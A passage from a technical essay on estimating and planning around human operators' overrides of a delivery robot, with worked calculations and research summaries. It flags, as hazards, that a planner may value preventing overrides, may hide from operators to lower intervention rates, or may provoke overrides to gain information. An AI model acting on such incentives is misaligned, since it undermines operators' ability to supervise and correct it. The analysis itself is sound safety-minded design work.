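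The agent then looks for a discriminator, which is a feature that its sensors provide but its model doesn't use, and which separates the cases. For example, a human may have approved half of a robot's requests to open a closed door. Once the robot takes the door's size into account, it finds that the human always approves light doors and always refuses heavy ones. The search works like this:

1. The agent picks an indiscriminate state that it has visited often enough, and splits its feedback records into a training set and a validation set.
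2. In the training set, it correlates each unused feature with each feedback signal. A strong negative correlation counts as much as a strong positive one.
3. It retrains the feedback profile with each of the best-scoring candidates.
4. It keeps the best one if this improves the predictions for the validation set by a set margin and makes no other state indiscriminate.

Basich and colleagues tested the method on their simulated campus robot. The simulated human considered three features missing from the robot's model: visibility at crosswalks, door size and whether doors opened by pushing or pulling. The human also gave random feedback 5% of the time. To make the search harder, the researchers added misleading features, such as a door colour that matched door size throughout one building. The robot needed 30 visits before it could treat a state as indiscriminate.

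With random deliveries, the improved robot learned to choose the right level of autonomy in almost all states, and it added only features that the human used. A standard competence-aware system improved by only a few per cent. With one fixed delivery, the standard system's share of correct choices stayed below 40%, even among the states it visited. It was more than 40 percentage points behind the improved robot, despite receiving over 100 more feedback signals.

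In the fixed delivery, even the improved robot never learned that visibility matters. Its route had only one crosswalk, where visibility was always the same, and a feature that never varies in the log can't explain differences between its entries. An engineer should therefore look for missing features in the combined records of many crossings, even if each crossing later gets its own estimates.

The standard system's deliveries kept having higher costs than its plans predicted, which was another sign of the problem. This gap almost closed for the improved robot. An engineer could run the same search on handback states to learn what makes operators reverse or drive on. At λ = 0.2, this would take about five times as many crossings.

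The search can succeed only if the robot's sensors record what the human sees. *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) describes a simulation in which this condition fails. A physician decides at each visit whether to give a patient a drug. The physician knows the patient's mood and whether the patient is poor, both of which affect the outcome, but the software agent meant to replace the physician sees only a hormone level. Even with the exact rewards and dynamics, this agent's best policy did no better than random choice, and the physician did worse than random. An agent that saw both the hormone level and the physician's intended decision outperformed all the others, because the intention carried information about the patient's mood and poverty, even though the physician used that information badly.

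Zhang and Bareinboim prove that an agent with access to the human's intended action can always do at least as well as one without it. The two do equally well if the human's choice depends only on things the agent also observes. Otherwise, the agent without access may keep doing worse however much it learns. Adding the intended action to the state fixes this. At the kerb, the robot could ask the operator whether they would cross now, and use the answer in its planning without having to follow it. An override reveals the operator's intention too late for that decision, since the robot is already in the road.

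### Overrides as a selected sample

The log shows what the robot does by itself only in crossings that the operator left alone. If the operator overrides 20 of 100 crossings, and in the other 80 the robot gets across 76 times and gets stuck 4 times, the log is consistent with a range of success rates without supervision. The rate could be anywhere from 76%, if the robot would have failed in all 20 overridden crossings, to 96%, if it would have got across in all of them.

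Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, provide evidence from software agents that counting each override as a failure that a person prevented overstates the number of failures. They collected 1,259 records of agents working on desktop and web tasks and identified 1,403 errors, such as typing into the wrong field. Two language models proposed the labels, and three researchers checked every one.

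Without intervention, the agents corrected 725 of the 1,403 errors (52%). They corrected 54.8% of errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks. In 172 of the 725 cases, the agent never visibly noticed its mistake and resolved it by carrying on. Recovery took a median of two steps in desktop tasks and three in web tasks, though the slowest took 78. A supervisor who stepped in at every error would have intervened 1,403 times, but at most 678 of the errors would have lasted to the end of the record without intervention.

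The number of unnecessary overrides depends on the agent. On desktop tasks where all three tested models made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 43.8% of them and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64.4%. Current models are well ahead of both and probably recover more often. An engineer who keeps using an older agent's override log may therefore underestimate a newer agent.

Recovering from errors doesn't guarantee success. Agents that corrected all their errors completed 60.0% of their tasks, compared with 20.6% for those that corrected none and 18.0% for those that corrected only some. The study couldn't compare waiting with stepping in, because the researchers only analysed records. Taking two steps to correct an error does little harm in a web form, but a robot that has stopped in front of a bus may not have time for them.

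One of the study's findings may be a result of selection. When an agent had recovered from one error and later made another of the same type, it recovered again in 76.0% of cases, compared with 47.5% when the later error was of a different type. Duan and colleagues interpret this as agents reusing what they have just learned. But every pair starts with an error that the agent corrected, so the same-type pairs probably contain more errors of the types that are easy to correct, and the difference could have appeared without any learning.

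A predictor can sometimes tell at the moment of an error whether the agent will recover. The study's best predictor, which uses the task and up to five recent steps, flagged 59% to 75% of the errors that would persist, depending on the model that made them. A similar predictor for the crossing would let an engineer weight each override by the chance that the robot would have failed.

Comparing operators can also show how much overrides prevent. Suppose one operator overrides 30% of crossings and another 10%, and the dispatcher assigns trips to them at random. If robots get stuck equally often under both, the first operator's extra overrides aren't preventing that. Replaying overridden crossings in a simulator gives a rougher estimate, but it puts nobody at risk.

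Selection also affects τ̂, because it describes only crossings that looked bad enough for the operator to step in. If operators become more cautious and start overriding milder cases, the mix of outcomes changes even if everyone drives as before.

### When the human misreads the state

An operator watching a grainy video feed may misread the situation and act on that misreading. *Computing Policies That Account For The Effects Of Human Agent Uncertainty* (Gopalakrishnan, Verma and Kambhampati, 2022) models this for people carrying out a policy from a planner. The central quantity is $p_c(\hat s \mid s)$, the probability that a person takes state $s$ for state $\hat s$. The model also includes the probability that a person hesitates between several states, and how often people then look again before acting.

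Their model can be carried over to overrides by adding $p_c$ to the earlier formula for τ:

$$\tau(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{\hat s} p_c(\hat s \mid s) \sum_{b \in A_H} \pi_H(b \mid \hat s,a)\,T_H(s' \mid s,b).$$

The operator chooses a manoeuvre for the state they believe the robot is in, $\hat s$, but the robot moves from its actual state, $s$. An operator who misses an approaching car in one override out of ten will drive across in front of it in some of those cases, even if they handle every situation they recognise perfectly.

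Gopalakrishnan and colleagues measured such confusion. They showed 16 people a coloured square for half a second and asked them to find the colour in a list that included two similar greens and two similar reds. People could ask to see the square again. The researchers counted the mistakes and second looks, and used the counts to plan a route through a grid in which each position had a colour. Another 20 people then followed both this plan and one that was optimal for a person who never makes mistakes. The researchers excluded one of the 20, who appeared to be guessing. People did better by 1.45 per run on average with the plan that allowed for confusion (p = 0.0147), in a task where reaching the goal earned 10.

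The better plan worked because confusing two states does harm only when they call for different actions. A robot could likewise choose to be overridden in places where the operator's likely mistakes wouldn't change the right manoeuvre. In a log, misreading may show up as manoeuvres that would have suited a slightly different situation, such as waiting for a car that has already turned off. It may also make overrides longer, because operators stop the robot to look again. An engineer can measure $p_c$ without any overrides by showing operators short clips from the robot's camera and asking what is on the road.

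These clips should come from moments just before real overrides, because whatever prompts a person to take control may also make the situation harder to read. This happened on Air France flight 447 in 2009. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigators, BEA, describes how ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the two copilots in control. Their inputs destabilised the flight path, they didn't connect the lost readings with the right procedure, and they never recognised that the aircraft had stalled. A warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds after the stall began, according to BEA's web page *Accident to the Airbus A330 registered F-GZCP operated by Air France*. The aircraft hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot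 disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

The crew didn't choose to take control, so this was not an override. But the fault that gave them control also took away information they needed, and an estimate of $p_c$ from normal flights would not have accounted for that loss. With a delivery robot, glare or a weak video link could prompt an override and also mislead the operator.

### When the human expects different results

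People can also see the situation correctly but be wrong about what will happen next. *Multi-View Decision Processes*, by Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, studies an agent and a human who want the same thing but use different transition functions. The agent uses $\mu_1$, which is correct, and the human uses $\mu_2$. The agent commits to a policy, and the human responds with whatever is best according to $\mu_2$, which may include overriding the agent and incurring a penalty.

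An agent could ignore the disagreement and plan as if the human shared its model. Compared with the best policy the two could follow together, it then loses at most

$$\frac{2\gamma\,\lVert \mu_1-\mu_2\rVert_1}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\lVert \mu_1-\mu_2\rVert_1$ is the total difference between the two models' next-state probabilities, for the state and actions where they disagree most. Each reward lies between 0 and 1. The bound is useful only if the models almost agree. With γ = 0.95, the value in the paper's experiments, the bound equals 760 times the difference, while the highest possible total reward is 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20. Once the difference exceeds about 0.026, the bound exceeds the most the agent could lose.

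In one simulation, a human overestimates the risk of accidents on a motorway and overrides the car to move it into a slower lane. Agents that knew about this mistaken belief did considerably better than one that assumed the human agreed with it. When overriding carried only a small penalty, the agent that assumed agreement did worse than one that adopted the human's mistaken model. The human's mistaken preference prevailed with both agents, but the human also incurred the override penalty with the one that assumed agreement.

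An agent has to infer what the human believes. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) studies "centaurs", human-machine pairs that act as one. The simulated human overrides the machine's action when another action looks better to it by more than the effort of intervening. The machine starts with many candidate models of the human and discards those that don't fit the overrides it observes.

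Suppose the operator at the crossing expects an average cost of 18 after an override and counts the effort of overriding as another 2. If they believe the robot gets stuck with probability $q$, they expect a cost of $10 + 50q$ from leaving it alone. They step in when this exceeds 20, which happens when $q$ is above 0.2. The true probability is 0.05, but an operator who believes it is 0.25 will override the robot every time.

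In a grid world where the human overestimated the chance that movements would fail, the machine identified the human's model in about 10 of 100 steps. It then did better than both the human alone and a machine that ignored the human's beliefs. When the researchers swapped the models, so that the human was right and the machine wrong, the machine again inferred the human's model and learned to perform about as well as the human. A machine can therefore infer what people believe from their overrides, but not whether those beliefs are right. Both results depend on simulated humans who follow the decision rule that the machine assumes.

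If an operator's expectations are wrong, many overrides will come in situations the robot usually handles well. Showing operators the robot's record is an easy remedy, but it may not convince them. Çelikok and colleagues describe a rover that can measure the quality of rocks from a distance. The rover's software correctly treats the sensor as good, but the human thinks it is poor, so a favourable reading hardly changes the human's mind. Repeating the measurement until the human agrees can take longer than driving to every rock. An operator who distrusts the robot's sensors may also distrust a record based on them.

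### People who change or respond to the plan

An estimate that was right when the engineer made it can be wrong a few months later. Operators learn what the robot can do, and in Anthropic's data experienced users of a coding agent interrupted it more often than new ones. The usual remedy is to give recent data more weight, but this reduces the effective sample size. If each crossing counts 2% less than the one after it, the log is equivalent to about 50 crossings however long it gets, which at λ = 0.2 means only about ten overrides.

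People also respond to what the agent is about to do. *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) simulates a person and a robot arm that each reach for one of four objects, two mugs and two bottles. The person wants a different type of object than the robot does, and switches if both seem to be reaching for the same type. One prediction model uses the recent movements of both arms, and another also uses the robot's plan for the next two seconds.

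Giving the model the plan reduced the error in the predicted final position from 0.12 to 0.09 overall, and from 0.40 to 0.30 around the moments when the person switched, which made up 18% of the data. Around those moments, the average error along the path was the same with and without the plan, so the plan mainly helped to predict where the movement would end, which is what matters for τ̂.

The robot that used the plan-based predictions finished in 1.9 seconds on average and collided in 1.9% of trials, compared with 2.5 seconds and 1.5% for the other robot. Its collision rate was similar, at 1.8%, with a person who never switched, although the training data contained nobody like that. The planner guards against every fairly likely movement, not only the most likely one. The collision rate doubled to 3.8% with a person who deliberately went for the robot's object.

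τ depends on the action the robot attempts but not on what it plans to do afterwards. This matters if the operator's screen shows the planned route. An operator who sees that the robot will turn left after the crossing may drive it to the left-hand corner, and estimates from before the screen showed routes won't include that. The engineer should then estimate τ separately for different displayed plans.

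λ may depend on the displayed plan too, so the engineer should test λ̂ against different plans. Pandya and colleagues designed their robot to use its influence on people. A delivery robot that did this with λ would again have a reason to hide behind the parked van, unless it held λ fixed when comparing ways of crossing.

### The wrong theory of the operator

Several of these repairs assume that the engineer knows roughly how people make decisions. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) tested what happens if the engineer's theory is wrong. In the simulation, two trucks block the road ahead of a robot car. The car does best if it merges in front of a human driver in the next lane, who then slows down to make room. One version of the robot had a "theory of mind". It assumed that the driver maximises a reward made of known factors, such as making progress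 and avoiding other cars, and it learned only the weight of each. Another version fitted a neural network to the driver's behaviour without any such theory.

When the theory was correct, the first robot could merge in front of the driver from the start. The second robot didn't improve with more data, even when the data came from its own driving. Its data had no examples of a driver making room, so it never tried to merge in front and never collected any. It caught up only when the researchers gave it records of the best possible driving, and it needed about ten times as much data.

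A delivery robot can get stuck in the same way. If τ̂ is too pessimistic and the robot switches to the underpass, it collects no more overrides at the crossing, so the error remains. An estimate that is too optimistic is easier to correct, because the robot keeps crossing. A fleet that has moved to the underpass could still occasionally send a supervised robot across to collect data.

The researchers then changed the simulated driver in eight ways that contradicted the theory. Some drivers had blind spots, some planned only one step ahead, some panicked when a car came close behind them, and some tried to stay in front of the robot. The robot with the wrong theory still did well. With enough data the neural network caught up in most cases, but it never did better.

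This was partly luck. The theory wrongly predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down. Because the robot planned only a few steps ahead, this mistake led it to merge, and the merge happened to turn out well later. Swamy and colleagues conclude that better predictions don't always lead to better plans. It also follows that a good result doesn't prove the prediction right. With λ = 0.2, the robot will cross under any τ̂ that gives an average cost after an override below 25. Punctual deliveries therefore can't confirm an estimate of 18, and the engineer has to compare τ̂ with the actual handback states.

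### Testing the crossing robot's estimates

An engineer would normally fit the estimates to the earlier part of the log and test them on overrides from the later part. Overrides from the same trip should stay on the same side of that split, since they share an operator and the weather. The crossing robot's τ̂ already uses all ten logged overrides, so the test has to use the next ten, which will take about 50 crossings to collect.

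The engineer can check the calibration of λ̂ first, because every crossing provides data for it. With a true λ of 0.2, 50 crossings contain between 5 and 16 overrides about 97% of the time. In this example λ hasn't changed, so λ̂ will probably pass, but the check doesn't measure where the overrides lead. The engineer should also repeat the check separately for each condition. In the van example, λ̂ is well calibrated over all crossings but wrong both with and without the van.

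The engineer can measure the surprise of each handback under τ̂, in bits, as $-\log_2 \hat\tau(s' \mid s,a)$. The lower the probability τ̂ gave to the state $s'$, the greater the surprise.

| Handback state | Estimate (τ̂) | True τ | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near kerb | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Far side | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Detour | 0.1 | 0.6 | 3.3 |

The surprise would average 1.36 bits if τ̂ were right, but it averages 2.43 bits with the true τ. Giving each of the three outcomes a probability of one third would bring the average to 1.58 bits, so the robot's estimate is worse than having none.

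A single detour proves little, because τ̂ predicts a detour in one of ten overrides. A simple rule is to raise an alarm if the ten new overrides include four or more detours. The alarm would go off 1.3% of the time if τ̂ is right and about 95% of the time under the true τ. The engineer should decide in advance to check after ten overrides, since checking after each one would cause more false alarms.

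The rule treats the estimate of 0.1 as exact, although it comes from one detour in ten overrides. Fisher's exact test compares the old and new counts and allows for chance in both. If nothing had changed and there were five detours in total, four or more would fall in the new set about 15% of the time. With seven in total, six or more would fall in the new set about 3% of the time. Four new detours are therefore a reason to look more closely, and six are a reason to stop relying on τ̂.

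The engineer can sort the overrides by date, operator, software version and road conditions. If the detours all happened during roadworks, the robot's state probably lacks a feature. If they all came from one operator, that person may need a separate estimate or a better video link. If they began when the company told operators to keep robots away from the kerb, the old log is out of date. Six detours are too few to confirm any of these explanations, and asking the operators will usually be quicker than waiting for another 50 crossings.

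The answer determines what to do with the old data. If three of the new overrides ended at the kerb, one on the far side and six on the detour, adding them to the old ten gives a τ̂ of 0.4, 0.25 and 0.35. Combining the sets is reasonable if both come from the same mix of conditions. If the company has changed its instructions, the combined estimate describes neither period, and the robot would keep crossing at an estimated cost of 14.9 when the true cost is 16.2.

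## Planning when the estimate of the human may be wrong

A wrong estimate of the operator hurts the delivery robot only if it leads to a worse choice. The τ̂ from the log puts the average cost after an override at 18. With the current operators' probabilities for the near kerb, the far side and the detour, it is actually

$$0.3 \times 20 + 0.1 \times 10 + 0.6 \times 40 = 31,$$

which is above the 25 at which the robot should switch to the underpass. Crossing therefore costs 16.2, more than the underpass's 15, although the robot still estimates it at 13.6.

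### How an error reaches the plan

The agent plans with $\hat P = (1-\hat\lambda)T + \hat\lambda\hat\tau$, while the system follows $P = (1-\lambda)T + \lambda\tau$. If $T$ is right, subtracting one from the other and rearranging gives

$$P - \hat P = (\lambda-\hat\lambda)(\tau - T) + \hat\lambda(\tau-\hat\tau).$$

Total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. The distance produced by two changes together can't exceed the sum of the distances they produce separately, so

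$$\mathrm{TV}(P,\hat P) \le |\lambda-\hat\lambda|\,\mathrm{TV}(\tau,T) + \hat\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(\tau,\hat\tau).$$

According to the first term, an error in λ̂ matters only where the human and the agent lead to different states. If the operator always finished the crossing by hand, τ and $T$ would be only 0.05 apart, and an error of 0.3 in λ̂ would misplace 0.015 of the probability. The current operators' τ is 0.9 from $T$, so the same error would misplace 0.27.

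In the second term, the error from a wrong τ̂ is proportional to how often people step in. The log's τ̂ differs from the current operators' τ by 0.5, so at λ = 0.2 the combined transition function is off by 0.1. If operators overrode only one crossing in 20, it would be off by 0.025. Even if every one of those overrides left the robot stuck in the road, the expected cost of crossing would be 0.95 × 12.5 + 0.05 × 60 = 14.9. Crossing would then be the better route for any τ, so the engineer could choose it without estimating τ.

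Dimitrakakis and colleagues give a related bound on the loss when a human acts on a wrong model of the world. The bound depends on how far the human's actual response differs from the ideal one, multiplied by how much the human's actions can change the next state. They point out that this can be much smaller than a bound based on the difference between the two models.

If a share of the probability is assigned to the wrong states, the expected cost changes by at most that share times the difference between the highest and lowest state costs. At the crossing, this bound is 0.1 × (60 − 10) = 5. The actual error is 2.6, because the misplaced probability belongs on the detour and not in the middle of the road.

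Over many steps, errors accumulate. The standard result is the simulation lemma, which compares the value of one fixed policy under two models. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the models' next-state distributions are at most δ apart in every state. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the original bound, which in terms of total variation is

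$$|V^\pi - \hat V^\pi| \le \frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The square has a simple explanation. About 1/(1 − γ) steps count towards the total, and a mistake at any of them can cost up to 1/(1 − γ) in later reward. With γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 38, although no policy can earn more than 20. It's so loose because it adds a fresh error at every step, even after the two forecasts have almost nothing left in common. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the forecasts still overlap. After $t$ steps the overlap is at least $(1-\delta)^t$, which is 35% after ten steps here. This gives

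$$|V^\pi - \hat V^\pi| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)},$$

or 13.1 in the example. They also prove that no smaller bound holds in general. In their worst case, the agent stays for ever in a state that pays 1 under one model, while under the other it slips at each step, with probability δ, into a state that pays nothing and has no exit. An operator who occasionally leaves a robot in a dead end that τ̂ omits would produce the same pattern. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from the tightness result that progress has to come from learning better models, since a cleverer analysis can't shrink the gap.

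These bounds use the largest error in any state, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls hard to assess in practice. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) has a version that averages the error over the states and actions the policy visits. For a delivery robot, a bad τ̂ at a crossing off its route doesn't affect the predicted cost of that route, though it may cause the planner to miss a better one. An error on the route can also count more than once if the robot retries a crossing. The table's cost of 20 for being held at the kerb assumes that a second attempt costs 13.6. With the current operators, a second attempt also costs more, which raises the cost of crossing from 16.2 to 16.4 if the robot always tries again.

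An agent that picks the best policy for a wrong model loses at most twice the bound, because the model may overrate the chosen policy and underrate the best one, each by as much as the bound. The robot's model is right about the underpass, at 15, but underestimates crossing by 2.6, at 13.6 instead of 16.2. The robot therefore crosses and loses 16.2 − 15 = 1.2 per trip. The other 1.4 of the error is the apparent advantage of crossing over the underpass.

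### Planning for the worst plausible operator

A robust Markov decision process replaces the single estimate with a set of possible models, and the agent chooses the policy whose worst case over that set is best. The idea goes back to at least 1973. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, credit papers by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui, both from 2005, with efficient algorithms for it. The usual set, according to Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, contains every distribution within some distance of an estimate. Applied only to τ, with costs instead of rewards, the planning equation becomes

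$$V(s) = \min_a \Big[ C(s,a) + \max_{\mathrm{TV}(\tau,\hat\tau)\le r}\ \sum_{s'} \big((1-\hat\lambda)T(s,a,s') + \hat\lambda\,\tau(s' \mid s,a)\big)V(s') \Big].$$

The radius $r$ says how far from τ̂ the operator's behaviour may lie. An engineer can solve the equation by repeated sweeps over the states:

1. Start with any guess for the costs-to-go.
2. For each state and action, rank the possible handback states by cost-to-go. Take probability $r$ from the cheapest ones and add it to the costliest.
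3. Work out the cost of each action with this worst τ, and keep the lowest as the state's new cost-to-go.
4. Repeat until the costs stop changing.

With discounting, each sweep shrinks the remaining error by a factor of γ, so the procedure always converges.

At the crossing, a radius of 0.2 moves 0.2 of the probability from the far side to the detour. This raises the cost after an override from 18 to 24 and the cost of crossing to 14.8, so the robot still crosses. At a radius of 0.25, the cost of crossing is 15.1, and the robot takes the underpass.

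The result depends just as much on which outcomes the set allows. If an override may also leave the robot stuck in the road, the worst τ within 0.2 puts the extra probability there. Crossing then has a cost of 15.6, and the choice already changes at a radius of 0.14. A dead end has infinite cost-to-go, so a set that allows it any probability rules out every action a person might override. The engineer has to give dead ends a large finite cost or keep them out of the set.

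Grand-Clément's notes contain a guarantee that helps to choose the radius. If the set has a 95% probability of containing the true model, the robust plan has at least a 95% probability of doing at least as well as its worst case over the set. For three outcomes and ten overrides, a standard and rather conservative inequality gives a radius of 0.49, far above the 0.23 at which the robot switches to the underpass. A radius below 0.23 would require 44 overrides, or about 220 crossings. The guarantee covers only errors due to chance, so it may not hold if the operators' instructions change.

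A robot can also lose by being cautious. If it takes the underpass when τ̂ is right, it loses 1.4 per trip, slightly more than the 1.2 it loses by crossing when operators have changed. A robust planner doesn't weigh these two losses by how likely they are.

The procedure picks the worst τ separately for each state and action, so the uncertainty set must allow every combination of those choices. Grand-Clément calls such a set "sa-rectangular" and shows that there is then always an optimal policy with one fixed action per state. Without this or a similar structure, the best policy may have to depend on the past, and even finding the worst case for a given policy can be NP-hard, so there is probably no fast general method.

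Real operators don't fit this structure well, because the same person may drive at every crossing. Suppose an operator turns left in somewhere between 30% and 70% of overrides. At one crossing a left turn leads to a cost of 40 and a right turn to 10, and at the next it's the other way round. If the operator overrides once at each crossing and turns left at the same rate at both, the average total cost is 50, whatever that rate is. A rectangular set allows a 70% rate at the first crossing and 30% at the second, which raises the average total to 62. Grand-Clément also covers sets with weaker links between states, including one called "lightning doesn't strike twice", which limits how many states can depart from the estimate. Such sets describe a single operator better but lose some of the convenient properties.

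### An adversary at the controls

Tessler and colleagues' model requires the engineer to specify only a probability α, not a set. With probability α, an adversary replaces the agent's action with whichever one is worst for the agent. They prove that this is a special case of a robust decision process. In the terms used here, it is the combined transition function with α in place of λ, where τ can be anything the agent's own actions could produce. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) describes the model as closely related to sets based on total variation. The two are related because replacing an action with probability α shifts at most α of the next-state probability.

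The algorithm alternates between two steps. It finds the agent's best policy against the current adversary, which is an ordinary planning problem, and then switches the adversary, in every state, to the action that looks worst for the agent one step ahead. The values converge to an equilibrium in which neither side can do better, and the agent has a deterministic optimal policy.

At the crossing, the adversary always chooses the detour. With α = 0.2, the expected cost of crossing is 0.8 × 12.5 + 0.2 × 40 = 18, and the robot prefers the underpass as soon as α exceeds 0.09. The method doesn't use the log's record of where operators went. Its worst case also excludes anything the robot couldn't do itself, such as a passer-by lifting it into a flower bed. Tessler and colleagues suggest that α could vary by state, but λ also varies by action. The engineer would therefore have to split the kerb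 into two states, "about to cross" and "about to take the underpass", and set α to zero in the second.

A neural-network version was tested on simulated robots that hop, walk or balance. Values of α between 0.1 and 0.15 worked best on the hopping robot, and 0.1 was used for the others without further tuning. In most of the tests, the robust policies did better than a standard one when the robot's mass changed or random actions replaced the chosen ones. They also usually did better with no disturbance. The exception was a pole-balancing task, where the robust policy did worse, possibly because an adversary of that strength kept the agent from learning to balance. Nobody deliberately steered these robots, so the results are evidence about sudden pushes more than about control by an operator.

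### Averaging over possible operators

A Bayesian planner gives each candidate τ a probability and updates these probabilities after every handback. For a single trip this makes little difference, because the expected cost is linear in τ and so depends only on the average of the candidates.

Accounting for doubt about τ̂ is useful when the robot can learn between trips. Suppose the engineer assigns a 20% probability that the company has told operators to use the detour, which would explain the τ with a cost of 31, and an 80% probability that the τ̂ estimated from the log still holds. The average cost after an override is then 20.6, the expected cost of crossing is 14.1, and the robot crosses. If the next override ends on the detour, which is six times as likely under the new instructions, the probability of the new instructions rises to 60%. The expected cost of crossing rises to 15.2, and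 the robot switches to the underpass. A single detour was weak evidence in the test of τ̂, but it is enough to change the plan here because the engineer had already specified an alternative and given it a 20% probability.

The fleet shouldn't necessarily stop crossing at that point. One more crossing is 0.16 worse than the underpass, but it has a 20% chance of producing another override. If that override ends at the kerb or on the far side, crossing becomes the better choice again. Averaged over all the possibilities, the information improves each later trip by about 0.04, which makes up for the 0.16 loss after four trips.

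Doing this calculation for every sequence of handbacks is much harder, because τ becomes a hidden part of the state and the agent has to plan over its own beliefs. Pandya and Liu (2022) write in *Safe and Efficient Exploration of Human Models During Human-Robot Interaction* that exact methods for such problems don't scale beyond a handful of states and actions. Their robot uses a simpler rule. When exploring, it picks the action that leads to the greatest uncertainty about the human model, to help reduce that uncertainty later, and a safety controller replaces this action with the nearest safe one. The controller guards against human movements within three standard deviations of the forecast, which gives a safety probability of 99.7% if the error model is right. In simulation, some exploration strategies improved the robot's model and enlarged the set of states it could safely use.

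Exploring τ is more awkward because a planner that values information about overrides has a reason to provoke them. The fleet's engineers should probably schedule the test crossings themselves.

### Losing confidence when people surprise the model

Bayesian updating can only shift belief among the candidates the engineer has listed. If operators do something that none of them predicts, the agent settles on the least bad candidate and may become very confident in it. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) addresses this by having the robot estimate how far to trust its whole model of the person.

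Their robot is a small drone that shares a room with someone walking. It predicts that the person takes step $u$ from position $x$ with probability

$$P(u \mid x;\beta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\beta Q(x,u')}},$$

where $Q$ measures how well the step serves the person's presumed goal. Researchers commonly read β as the person's rationality. Fisac and colleagues treat it as confidence in the model. At a high β the forecast is a narrow path to the goal, and at zero every step is equally likely. The robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates them after every step it observes, with older steps gradually losing influence. When the person leaves the expected path, low values of β gain weight and the forecast spreads out. The planner rejects any position where the chance of a collision exceeds 1%, so it then keeps a greater distance.

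The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them with a simulated drone. They compared the adaptive β with a fixed low one (0.05) and a fixed high one (10) in three settings:

- When the person walked straight to a goal the robot knew about, all three methods were similarly safe and fast.
- When the person walked round a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about, the adaptive robot generally kept further away than both others and also reached its destination sooner.
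- When the person headed for two known goals and then an unknown one, the distances were similar, but the adaptive robot was several seconds faster.

The recorded people couldn't react to the drone, and the method assumes people don't. The planner also approximates the chance of a collision over a whole path by the highest chance at any one moment. This underestimates the risk, and the robot relies on frequent replanning to make up for it.

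An engineer could apply the same idea to overrides by raising each probability in τ̂ to the power β and rescaling them to sum to 1. Setting β = 1 gives the original estimate. At β = 0.5 the probabilities are 0.43 for the kerb, 0.38 for the far side and 0.19 for the detour, and at β = 0 all three are equal. A detour is 3.3 times as likely at β = 0 as at β = 1. If the robot starts with even odds between those two values, two detours in a row shift the odds to 11 to 1 in favour of β = 0, at which the estimate is useless.

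The robot would still keep crossing. With three equally likely outcomes, the cost after an override is 23.3 and crossing costs 14.7, which is less than the underpass. Widening a forecast helps the drone because its planner reacts to even a small chance of a collision. The delivery robot averages over outcomes, and a wider forecast doesn't give extra weight to the bad outcomes that the current operators tend to cause. At the crossing, low confidence is therefore more useful as a signal to plan differently, for example with a larger radius in the robust method, than as a reason to widen the forecast.

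Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021) later took a similar approach for cars in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*. They built a safety monitor that takes control from a robot car's planner when a collision could become unavoidable. Traditional monitors guard against everything the other driver could physically do, but this one guards only against actions that are reasonably likely under a model of the driver. As the model's predictions fail, the monitor returns to guarding against everything physically possible. The table shows the share of time the monitor was in control and the improvement in the robot car's reward in a simulated roundabout, with 20 interactions for each kind of driver.

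| Simulated driver | Full worst case | Adaptive monitor | Gain in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model | 23.3% | 4.7% | 27.8% |
| Follows it imperfectly | 29.8% | 7.3% | 18.3% |
| Ignores the robot car | 42.1% | 41.7% | 0.1% |

None of these runs ended in a collision. Without the confidence estimate, the robot car relied on the model completely and collided with the driver who ignored it in 25% of interactions. With the confidence estimate but a model in which drivers never respond to the robot car, the monitor intervened about as often as the traditional one, because cooperative drivers kept acting in ways the model did not predict. An adaptive planner therefore still needs a reasonably good model for its normal state, or it will spend most of its time planning for the worst case.

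*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) extends the approach to neural-network predictors, widening the forecast when a driver does something to which the network had given a low probability. In one simulated case, a car made a U-turn from the wrong lane while the robot car approached at 21 metres per second. With the confidence estimate, the robot car detected the danger 52 metres before the stop line and braked gently. Without it, the robot car detected the danger at 10 metres, braked as hard as it could and crashed. The results were the same in a second case, where a driver failed to yield at a stop sign. Nakamura and Bansal chose both cases because the predictor was likely to fail in them, and hand-tuned the lowest confidence level to work in both, so the results don't show how often the method would brake unnecessarily in ordinary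 traffic.

### Why pessimism makes a robot avoid people

Assuming the worst of the operator also raises the estimated cost of overrides, which gives the planner more reason to prevent them. Without overrides, a crossing has a cost of 12.5. Any increase above that is the most the robot would accept per crossing to keep people from taking control.

| Assumption about the operator | Cost after an override | Cost of crossing | Worth paying to prevent overrides |
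|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate from the log | 18 | 13.6 | 1.1 |
| Worst τ within 0.2 | 24 | 14.8 | 2.3 |
| Worst τ within 0.2, stuck state allowed | 28 | 15.6 | 3.1 |
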